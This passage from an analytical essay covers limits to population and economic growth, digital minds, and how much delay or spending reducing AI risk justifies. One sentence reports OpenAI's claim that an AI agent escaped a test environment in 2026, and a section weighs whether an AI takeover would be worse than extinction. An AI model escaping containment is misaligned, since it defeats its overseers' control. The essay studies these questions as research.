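The supply of chips is also growing quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year and the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold.

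One estimate in the survey assumes that a digital mind needs as much computation as a human brain, about 10^15 operations a second, which is roughly what one Nvidia H100 chip can do. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s in January 2026, enough to run about 15 million such minds. If that capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, it could run eight billion minds after six or seven years and a trillion after about twelve. The estimate for the brain could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but that would move each date by only about two and a half years.

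Energy may be a tighter limit. Those 15 million H100 equivalents needed over 10 gigawatts, or about 670 watts each. At that rate, eight billion copies would draw 5.3 trillion watts. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) estimates that humanity currently controls about 12 trillion watts. A trillion copies would need more than fifty times humanity's current supply, so the forecast for year ten requires much more efficient chips, a much larger energy supply, or both. Governments could also restrict copying, or demand for digital minds could disappear.

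It is unsettled whether any of these copies would have welfare. The median participant thought it 90% likely that digital minds are possible in principle and 65% likely that someone will create one by 2100, but Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who take the idea seriously. Participants did not agree on whether the minds' lives would be good overall, though they leaned slightly towards thinking so. Developers might design the minds to be happy, or might neglect their welfare and make them suffer during training. Copies that feel nothing would add nothing to a welfare stream, however many there are, and if their lives are worse than nothing, rapid copying would produce the doubling future with every entry negative.

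Even the number of minds is unclear. One participant wondered whether all the copies in a company's data centres might share a single experience. Digital minds could also run much faster than brains. *Digital Minds*, a forum post on research questions, suggests that a digital mind might fit many lifetimes into a few hours. This would add welfare only if welfare depends on how long an experience feels to the mind rather than on clock time.

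### The cubic limit

However easily minds can be copied, each copy needs some matter and energy, and the speed of light limits how fast anyone can collect them. Settlers who leave home at time 0 can be no further away than ct at time t, where c is the speed of light. They can therefore have reached a sphere with a volume of at most (4π/3)(ct)³. If matter has an average density of ρ and each person needs at least an amount m of it, then

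population at time t ≤ (4π/3) × c³ × ρ × t³ / m

Making minds smaller lowers m, which allows a larger population at every date. But the limit still grows only as the cube of time, so any exponential eventually exceeds it. A population can grow exponentially for a while by using more of the matter it has already reached. Once it uses all of that matter as efficiently as possible, it can grow only as fast as the sphere's volume.

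Cubic growth is slow by comparison. If a population grows as t³, with t in years, its annual growth rate is about 3/t, which is 2% after 150 years, 0.3% after 1,000 and 0.003% after 100,000.

Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, apply the limit to the Milky Way. Its entire mass would make about 4 × 10^40 human bodies of 70 kilograms each. Growing from eight billion people to that number takes 102 doublings, or under 3,600 years at 2% a year. But light takes about 60,000 years to reach the far end of the galaxy, so the population would run out of reachable matter long before it had used the whole galaxy.

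The same limit applies to economic growth. At 2% a year, world output would be 10^860 times its present level after 100,000 years. Sandberg and Manheim suppose instead that the whole galaxy is immediately turned into people, who each produce a million dollars' worth of goods a year for those 100,000 years. That would be an average return of only 0.08% a year on everything humanity could invest today.

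### How many doublings are left

Ord gives the power available to civilizations of different sizes. The table uses these figures to show how many times humanity's 12 trillion watts could double before reaching each level, and how long that would take.

| Source of power | Watts | Doublings from today | Years at 2% growth | Years at one doubling per nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 2 × 10^17 | 14 | 490 | 11 |
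| The Sun | 4 × 10^26 | 45 | 1,570 | 34 |
| The Milky Way | 4 × 10^37 | 81 | 2,850 | 61 |
| Every galaxy we could affect | 4 × 10^46 | 111 | 3,900 | 84 |

Growth at either rate could continue until it used all the Sun's light, but not until it used all the galaxy's light, because nobody could reach the other stars in time. If computing power kept doubling every nine months and its energy use grew in proportion, exponential growth would end within a human lifetime.

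Errors in these figures change the number of doublings very little. About 98% of matter is dark matter or thin gas between galaxies, which may be unusable, but excluding it would remove fewer than six doublings. If spacecraft could travel at only a tenth of the speed of light, they would reach a thousandth as much matter, which would remove ten doublings.

The region we could affect contains about 10^70 joules of energy, counting matter and dark energy as well as starlight. Humanity's yearly energy use could double 164 times before a single year used all of it. If minds used energy more efficiently, the population could double more times, but not indefinitely. By Sandberg and Manheim's figures, the reachable universe can store at most 8.3 × 10^121 bits of information. A population that started with one mind could double 405 times before each mind had only one bit.

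A ceiling on population can reverse the ranking of the doubling and tripling futures. Suppose each population grows to 10^40 people and then stays at that size. The tripling population reaches the ceiling in period 85 and the doubling population in period 134, when the tripling future's running total is more than twice as high. But each life in the doubling future is worth ten times as much, so from then on that future gains ten times as much per period, and it takes the lead permanently in period 138. The tripling future is still better if civilization ends before then.

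### Why cubic growth ends too

The expansion of space is speeding up, and in the long run the distances between distant galaxies will double every 12 billion years. On a map that stretches with space, so that these galaxies keep their places, light will then cover only half as much distance in each 12 billion years as in the previous 12 billion. The distances on the map add up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., which stays below 2, so light leaving Earth today will never reach some galaxies.

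Ord puts the limit of reachable space at 16.5 billion light years and estimates that about 20 billion galaxies lie within it. Sandberg and Manheim use 14.5 billion light years. Travelling at close to the speed of light, settlers could reach half of the reachable galaxies within 30 billion years and 99% within 100 billion. After about 150 billion years, the 55 galaxies of our Local Group will be cut off from all the others. Settlement could therefore resemble the cubic future for a long time, but the number of reachable galaxies is limited.

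This makes delay much less harmful than in the doubling future. Waiting a year before setting out loses about three galaxies, or one part in five billion. Ord points out that the wait is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by even one part in five billion. In the doubling future, it was worth accepting a 50% risk of extinction to avoid a delay of one period.

The number of galaxies settlers could reach depends on dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. Cosmologists describe dark energy by a number w, its pressure divided by its energy density. If w is below −1/3, expansion keeps accelerating and only finitely many galaxies are reachable. The best estimates in 2021 put w within about 10% of −1. If w were above −1/3, settlers could in principle keep reaching new galaxies forever. But Ord notes that most matter may have decayed by the time they arrived,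 and that they would eventually meet other expanding civilizations, which might leave each with a finite share.

### Heat death and Dyson's scheme

A civilization that has stopped growing could still last a very long time. New stars will form for 1 to 100 trillion years. Much later, according to Sandberg and Manheim, protons will decay and black holes will evaporate, leaving single particles too far apart to affect each other. This is one version of the heat death of the universe, the state in which no usable energy remains.

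Most lives might come after the growth is over. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to the temperature. The background temperature of space is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will fall to a floor of around 10^−30 degrees. The same energy could then support up to 10^30 times as much computation. Ord treats this as an upper bound because hardware may never work reliably in such cold.

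Dyson's 1979 hibernation scheme depends on these falling temperatures, because people who wake in colder surroundings need less energy to think. If they woke for a year at a time and each active year used half as much energy as the last, infinitely many active years would need only twice the energy of the first. They would never notice the gaps, so their lives might seem continuous to them.

Ord estimates that such a future is worth only about log(ω) because of the length of the gaps. If the first hibernation lasts one year and each later one lasts twice as long, there are about 30 active years in the first billion years and about 330 in the first 10^100. Under overtaking, this future is better than any future that ends, but it may take a very long time to get ahead. Suppose a billion people hibernate in this way, and a rival civilization has 10^50 years of good life in total before dying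 out. The hibernators' running total would take about 2^(10^41) years to catch up.

Accelerating expansion rules out Dyson's scheme because the surroundings stop cooling at a minimum temperature. Each thought then takes at least a fixed amount of energy, so a finite supply allows only finitely many thoughts. Krauss and Starkman went further in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), concluding that eternal material life is implausible in any universe. Ord is slightly more open to the scheme, which he thinks "may just be possible" if w is above −1/3.

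### Is attainable value finite?

Sandberg and Manheim conclude that no decision can create infinite value unless current physics is wrong in fundamental ways. They argue that the limits on space, time and information together allow only finitely many arrangements of the matter we can reach. For a total utilitarian, value is then finite because it is the sum of the finite welfare of finitely many people.

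The paper also tries to cover the view that some goods are infinitely better than others. Suppose there are three goods, at most M units of each can exist, and any amount of a higher good is better than every possible amount of the lower ones. We can represent this ranking with finite numbers by giving a unit of the lowest good a value of 1, the middle one M + 1 and the highest (M + 1)². The paper gives the highest good a value of M² + 1, which is too small, since M units of the middle good are worth M² + M. With the correction, the argument shows that such a ranking never requires infinite numbers in a finite universe.

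The weak point is the assumption about physics. A commenter on the forum post *The Upper Limit of Value* put the chance that physics is mistaken in a way that allows infinities at more than 0.1%, which is enough to make expected value infinite. Sandberg and Manheim accept that the chance isn't zero. They suggest ignoring outcomes so improbable that no possible evidence could convince anyone they had happened, but one in a thousand is far more probable than that. They also suggest that we need not be risk-neutral about a single, unrepeatable gamble on the laws of nature. That is a view about how to choose between gambles, so their physics makes infinite value unlikely but doesn't remove it from the decision.

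### Remaining routes to an infinite future

People might be able to create or enter new universes. Krauss and Starkman suggest at the end of their paper that strong gravity might let life or information cross apparent boundaries into "baby universes", though they offer this as a hope rather than a prediction. If it worked, and people in each new universe could create several more, the cubic limit would no longer apply, because each universe would have its own space. This is the only route considered here by which people could bring about something like the doubling or tripling future.

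Another possibility is endless computation, either by a computer that runs forever, which faces the same problems as Dyson's scheme, or by one that completes infinitely many steps in a finite time. The second kind could find out whether any given program ever stops by running all of its steps. Alan Turing proved that no ordinary computer can do this for every program. *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes* (Ord 2024) reports that computer scientists and physicists generally assume no physical machine can either, and regard proposals for such machines as fanciful.

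Ord adds that the part of the universe we can affect may have only finitely many possible states. If so, no quantity in it could grow forever, and a computer that never stopped would have to repeat earlier states, so any mind it ran would eventually repeat experiences. Such a future would at best resemble the steady future, and only if repeated experiences count each time.

Infinitely many minds might also appear without anyone creating them. After heat death, random fluctuations could form brains, which physicists call Boltzmann brains. These fluctuations would be extremely rare, but they would continue forever if space did. They would happen at a steady average rate within any fixed region, so their number across all of space would grow with its volume. Because that volume will eventually double every 4 billion years, the population of Boltzmann brains would grow exponentially.

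Some physicists have taken this as a sign that space won't last forever. If almost all observers were brief fluctuations, it would be surprising that our own observations are so orderly. *Is Our Universe Likely to Decay within 20 Billion Years?* (2006) argued on these grounds that the universe will probably decay before such observers become too numerous. *The Lifetime of the Universe* (2005) reported that several theorists had independent reasons to think a universe with accelerating expansion is unstable, though the limits they gave on its lifetime were as long as 10^(10^122) years.

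Boltzmann brains make no difference to most decisions, since the odds of each one existing are the same whatever we choose. Sandberg and Manheim note one exception, an action that destroyed space itself, for example by triggering the collapse of the vacuum to a lower energy state. This would prevent all of them from existing. Whether that would be a loss depends on whether their brief lives are good or bad.

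## Reducing AI risk compared with other priorities

If a society can build very powerful AI soon, waiting may give it time to make the AI safer, but it also postpones any benefits. Whether the extra safety is worth the delay depends mostly on how welfare would grow afterwards. In one simple example, the longest delay worth accepting ranges from two months to over a hundred million years.

### When a delay is worth it

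Suppose, as a worked example with invented odds, that building the technology now gives civilization an 80% chance of surviving, and waiting k years raises the chance to 90%. If civilization survives, total welfare multiplies by g every year. A future that starts k years late then ends up with only 1/g^k of the running total it would have had. The expected total is in proportion to 0.8 if we build now and to 0.9/g^k if we wait, so waiting is better as long as

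g^k < 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125

If growth levels off, the calculation is different. Suppose welfare stays constant for D years and ends at a fixed date, such as when the stars burn out. Waiting uses up k of those years, so it is better if 0.9 × (D − k) is more than 0.8 × D, or equivalently if k is less than D/9.

| Growth if civilization survives | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|
| Doubles every year, forever | 2 months |
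| 2% a year, forever | 5.9 years |
| Cubic, forever | Any finite delay |
| Levels off for a billion years | 111 million years |

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considered a future like the one in the last row. He concluded that a one-percentage-point cut in existential risk (the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential) is worth a delay of over 10 million years. If computers around each of the 10^13 stars in our supercluster of galaxies used the star's energy to run human minds, every century of delay would lose about 10^38 lives. That seems to favor speed, but galaxies last for billions of years, and a century is only a ten-millionth of a billion years. The formula above gives a similar result, since raising the odds from 80% to 81% is worth a delay of D/81, or about 12 million years if D is a billion years.

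Bostrom set infinite populations aside in a footnote, but they make a great difference. If growth continued at 2% forever, the same percentage-point reduction in risk would be worth a delay of less than eight months. If welfare doubled every year, the figure would be about six and a half days. Bostrom's advice to put safety before speed therefore depends on growth eventually slowing, as known physics implies it must.

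### Proposals to pace AI

In late 2026, leading AI companies began to discuss delays of this kind. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show they had enough safeguards before exceeding each limit. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) pointed out that the proposal did not specify where to set the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

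OpenAI has suggested measuring models by how well they predict text after the first stage of training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies promise not to cross each limit until they reach some milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published the equivalent figures for Anthropic, but warned that the measure has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so a company could use that stage to make its models more capable while staying within the limit.

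A delay that ends at a safety milestone makes more sense than one that ends on a fixed date. In the example, waiting another year is worthwhile if it raises the odds of survival by a larger percentage than welfare would have grown. At odds of 80% and endless growth of 2%, the odds must rise by about 1.6 percentage points a year. If welfare will instead stay level for a billion years, a rise of one in a billion is enough. Anyone applying this rule needs to know whether the odds are improving. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing some relevant evidence, including how much AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee AI agents.

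The formula leaves out two features of real pauses. Pausing AI training does not stop the rest of the economy, so a one-year pause sets growth back by less than a year. But a pause may not improve the odds at all if less careful developers carry on. OpenAI says that in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a test environment, it stopped training and testing its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". It wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

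### What a delay costs people alive today

Delay also matters to someone who cares only about people who already exist, because many of them will die while waiting. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, examines the timing from their point of view and leaves future generations for later work. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching it now and never launching it, launching increases average life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds 97%:

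(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

The threshold is so high because the assumed gain is so large. If superintelligence extended people's remaining lives only from 40 to 60 years, the acceptable risk would be 33%.

When Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time, the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is longest when safety research makes fairly slow but steady progress. If progress is fast, the risk soon becomes small, and if progress is very slow, waiting achieves little. Bostrom advises reaching the necessary capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

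In the same model, if one in forty people dies each year, raising the chance of success from 80% to 90%, the odds used earlier, justifies a delay of at most just under five years. Deaths among people alive today therefore limit the delay about as much as endless 2% growth would. For someone who counts future generations equally and expects growth to level off, those deaths are still a great loss, but they hardly change how long to wait.

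### Faster growth against lower risk

If exponential growth never ends, a permanently higher growth rate is better than any one-off cut in risk. Removing a 20% risk of extinction raises expected welfare by a quarter in every later year. Raising annual growth from 2% to 2.1% adds little at first, but the gain compounds. Suppose one society removes the risk and grows at 2%, while another keeps the risk and grows at 2.1%. The second society's expected running total overtakes the first's after about 280 years and stays ahead. Faster growth is therefore better by both running totals and hyperreal values.

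A lasting reduction in the hazard rate, h, is different because its effect compounds. Expected welfare is multiplied by (1 − h) × g each year, so lowering the hazard from 0.2% to 0.1% has almost the same effect as raising growth from 2% to 2.1%. But the hazard can't fall below zero, so eliminating a 0.2% hazard would add only about as much as 0.2 percentage points of extra growth, while growth itself has no upper limit in this model.

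This result fails under physical limits, because faster growth then only brings civilization to its maximum size sooner. Growing from humanity's present power supply to the Sun's whole output takes about 1,575 years at 2% a year and 1,501 years at 2.1%. If civilization then uses the Sun's light for a billion years, reaching that output 74 years earlier adds less than one part in ten million to its total welfare. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in ten million would do more good. The case for growth could be restored only by a chance that physics allows endless exponential growth, and only for someone willing to base decisions on very small probabilities of infinite gains.

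A lasting cut in the hazard remains valuable after growth ends. If the hazard stays at 0.2% a year, a steady civilization survives for about 500 years on average, and halving the hazard doubles that to 1,000. Raising the odds of surviving one dangerous period from 80% to 90% increases the civilization's expected welfare by only an eighth. So safety work is much more valuable if it produces institutions or methods that keep the risk lower.

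Growth can also affect the hazard. Bostrom describes a model by the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner in which humanity goes through a period when it can build extremely dangerous technology but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth would shorten this period. Suppose the hazard is 0.2% a year until people are four times as rich. At 2% growth, this takes 70 years and civilization has an 87% chance of surviving them. At 3% growth, it takes 47 years and the chance is 91%. But this calculation assumes that danger accumulates with time. If each new technology brings a fixed risk, faster invention only brings the same risks sooner.

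### How long our influence lasts

These comparisons assume, as longtermists generally do, that surviving the next few decades makes a difference for a very long time. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and William MacAskill supposed that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. If 10^18 people could live in the future, which was one of their lower estimates, every $100 would do as much good as saving a million lives. If only 10^14 people could, every $100 would do as much good as saving a hundred lives.

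The philosopher David Thorstad has questioned the assumption that humanity will be much safer once it has got through the present period. The value of reducing risk now depends partly on that assumption. Suppose every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and every century that humanity survives is equally good. The expected number of good centuries is then (1 − r)/r. Removing this century's risk completely but leaving the later ones unchanged would raise the number to 1/r, a gain of only one century whatever the value of r. At a risk of 20% per century the number rises from 4 to 5, and at 1% it rises from 99 to 100.

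This argument also depends on growth. If the risk is 20% per century and welfare grows by a quarter each century, or about 0.22% a year, the growth exactly offsets the risk, so the expected total is infinite. Thorstad's objection is therefore strongest if the population levels off while the risk stays high.

Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* uses a more detailed model to test whether the difficulty of predicting the far future defeats the case for trying to improve it. The model compares spending $1 million on public health in poor countries with spending it on research to reduce existential risk. The public health spending would save about 333 lives at $3,000 each, or 10,000 years of healthy life. For the research, Tarsney assumed that if humanity devoted all its labour to survival for a thousand years, its chance of surviving that period would rise by at least one percentage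 point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10^−14. Tarsney considers this estimate far too pessimistic and uses it to make the test hard for longtermism.

Even if the research saves civilization, a later event may cancel its effect. Civilization might die out anyway, or another intelligent species might have taken its place if it had died out. Tarsney calls these nullifying events. If they happen at an average rate of r a year, the chance that none has happened by year t is e^(−rt), so

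value of the research = 2 × 10^−14 × the sum, over all future years t, of (welfare in year t) × e^(−rt)

Like extinction discounting, this gives less weight to later welfare for reasons other than time preference. The table shows how many times more valuable the research would be than the public health spending. In the cubic version, people spread to other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, with about 300 million people per star. In the steady version, humanity stays in the solar system and produces as much welfare each year as it does now.

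| Nullifying events per year | Cubic growth | Steady state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 million | 450 billion | 1.2 |

The research is better in the cubic version if nullifying events happen less often than about once in 7,400 years (0.000135 times a year). In the steady version, they must happen less often than once in 83 million years (0.000000012 times a year). That is a very demanding limit, but less pessimistic assumptions loosen it greatly. If the research raised the chance of survival by one in ten billion and the solar system eventually supported a hundred times as much welfare, a rate below 0.006 a year would be enough.

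Tarsney then allowed for uncertainty about the model. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity settles the stars and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance that nullifying events happen only once in a million years, the research is at least 47 times as valuable as public health. Almost all of that value comes from this unlikely case, and even then the research has only a tiny chance of making any difference. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism still holds if we maximize expected value, but that it may depend on the tiny probabilities that make many people distrust such reasoning. The probabilities are much larger with a more optimistic estimate of what the research achieves.

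### AI takeover and the values of the future

In Tarsney's example, the research succeeds if the reachable universe contains an intelligent civilization. An AI takeover would not necessarily count as a failure by that standard, because AI systems that replaced humanity could build a vast civilization. How bad the takeover would be would then depend on whether that civilization's digital minds have welfare and whether their lives are good.

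Suppose the population would be equally large under human control and after a takeover, and each life under human control would be worth 1. Preventing an otherwise certain takeover is then worth the following share of the human-controlled future's value.

| Welfare of each life after a takeover | Value of preventing the takeover |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, or no minds with welfare | 1 |
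| −1 | 2 |

If digital minds would have good lives after an AI takeover, preventing a takeover is worth less than preventing extinction and could even make the future worse. If their lives would be bad, preventing a takeover is worth more than preventing extinction. Work on AI safety and work on the welfare of digital minds could therefore both be urgent, and we can't assume that either achieves the other's aims.

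Whether AI systems' lives would be good or bad matters even more if their population grows explosively. Suppose humans would produce the doubling future and AI systems would produce the tripling future, with each AI life worth 0.1. Running totals rank the AI takeover higher from period 8 onwards. If each AI life were worth −0.1 instead, the takeover would be far worse than extinction. Average welfare ranks human control higher in both cases. An advocate of AI safety who relies on running totals would therefore need to show that AI populations would grow more slowly, that AI systems would have bad lives, or that welfare isn't the only thing that matters.

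Changing the values of a human-controlled future can also be worth a lot. If better values or institutions made every future life 10% better, expected welfare would rise as much as if the chance of survival rose from 80% to 88%. But a change in values might not last as long as survival does. Tarsney thinks that later generations could more easily undo such a change, or make it themselves if we did not. In the cubic version of the model, raising the rate of nullifying events from one in 100,000 years to one in 10,000 lowers the value of an intervention about 10,000-fold. Preventing extinction therefore has a large advantage unless something keeps the new values in place. Tarsney notes that some values and institutions might become locked in after a certain time. Changing those beforehand would have a lasting effect, but it is difficult to know which ones they are.

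### Saving to give later

Instead of funding any of this now, a donor could invest the money and give more later. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, a fund doubles in about 14 years. But if AI will soon settle how the future goes, the money may arrive too late. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that this happens before anyone spends the fund. Waiting one year then multiplies the expected value of the gift by 1.05 × 0.8 = 0.84. Waiting is better only if that chance is below about 4.8% a year.

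According to Anthropic, AI systems have begun to do more of the work of building their successors, which makes a long wait look risky. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the outside evaluator METR, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Tarsney argues more generally for spending early on survival, because money spent in 500 years can't prevent a catastrophe before then. Saving is more attractive for other purposes. A donor who expects AI to go well, or who thinks nobody yet knows how to make it safer, might reasonably keep some money for problems that people will understand better later. If investments and populations both grew forever, though, waiting another year might always seem better, as in the postponed splurge.

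### Helping people now

Reducing AI risk could also save the lives of people who already exist. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks how much spending this benefit alone would justify. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million. On that basis, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per person. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output to limit deaths from Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%.

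Jones's main example assumes a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in about ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending one full year's output would remove a quarter of it. Even with no weight on future generations, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of output every year for ten years. Across 10 million simulations with other assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1%. It was zero in about a third of them, usually because the risk was small or hard to reduce.

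These shares seem too high given the model's figures. Jones calculates that eliminating the removable risk would be worth 60% of one year's output. Spending 15.8% of output a year for ten years costs 158% of one year's output and removes only two thirds of that risk, so it costs about four times what it is worth. The formula appears to compare the benefit of ten years' spending with the cost of one. If we count all ten years' cost and change nothing else, the best amount to spend is zero at a 1% risk, about 8% of output at a 5% risk and about 16% at a 10% risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, so very large spending could still be justified for the sake of people alive now.

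In this model, counting future people also increases the best amount to spend. In Jones's version, that amount is 29.5% of output if we count just one future generation as large as the present one. When the cost of all ten years is included and the risk is 1%, counting that generation raises the best amount from zero to about 5%.

The model probably understates how useful the first few billion dollars would be, since it assumes that even spending a whole year's output would remove only half of the removable risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, spending $1 billion is worthwhile for Americans alone if it lowers their risk of death by about 3 in 10 million. But charities can save lives for far less. At Tarsney's figure of $3,000 a life, $1 billion of public health spending saves about 333,000 people. To save as many people on average, out of the eight billion now alive, the same money would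 have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.004 percentage points.

| Assumed effect of $1 billion on extinction risk | Present lives saved on average |
|---|---|
| Tarsney's deliberately low estimate | 0.16 |
| 0.001 percentage points, as Greaves and MacAskill supposed | 80,000 |
| 0.01 percentage points, from a 2017 estimate by Benjamin Todd | 800,000 |

Under the first two assumptions, public health is therefore better for people alive today, while under the third, reducing extinction risk is. Someone who counts future generations may still prefer reducing extinction risk in all three cases. Jones's argument that AI safety is worth funding for selfish reasons may persuade a government that already spends millions to save each life, but a donor choosing between charities needs much stronger evidence that the money would reduce the risk.

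### Which rankings support which priority

| Ranking | Preventing extinction | Faster growth | Better future lives | Helping people now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running totals or hyperreal values | Strong support | Decisive if growth is endless | Strong support | Outweighed by lasting changes |
| Average welfare per person | Depends on who else exists | No support in itself | Strong support | No weight if the population is infinite |
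| Strongly anonymous rankings | No verdict | No support in itself | Only if the long-run floor rises | Support for people below the floor |
| Extinction discounting | Support, if the sum is finite | Support, if the sum is finite | Support, if the sum is finite | Strongest support |
| Adding up across places | Strong support | Often no verdict if growth is explosive | Support if growth is slow | Outweighed by lasting changes |

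The case for putting AI risk first is strongest for someone who adds up welfare and expects growth to level off after a very long time. They have reason to accept long delays and to prefer lasting safety to speed, provided that an AI takeover would not leave a better civilization than the human one. If growth never levelled off, adding up welfare would instead favour raising the growth rate.

Extinction discounting makes it easiest to compare present and future benefits, because it can give both a finite value. If the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year and the population is constant, the whole future counts for about as much as a thousand years of life at the present population. Helping people now can then be worth as much as a small improvement to the long-run future. However, the method was designed for risks that policy hardly affects, so using it to value AI safety means comparing different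 extinction rates instead of assuming a fixed one.

Strongly anonymous rankings favour the present in a different way. If later generations are much better off, today's poorest people may be well below the long-run floor. Curing their illnesses would then count as an improvement, even though infinitely many people will live after them.
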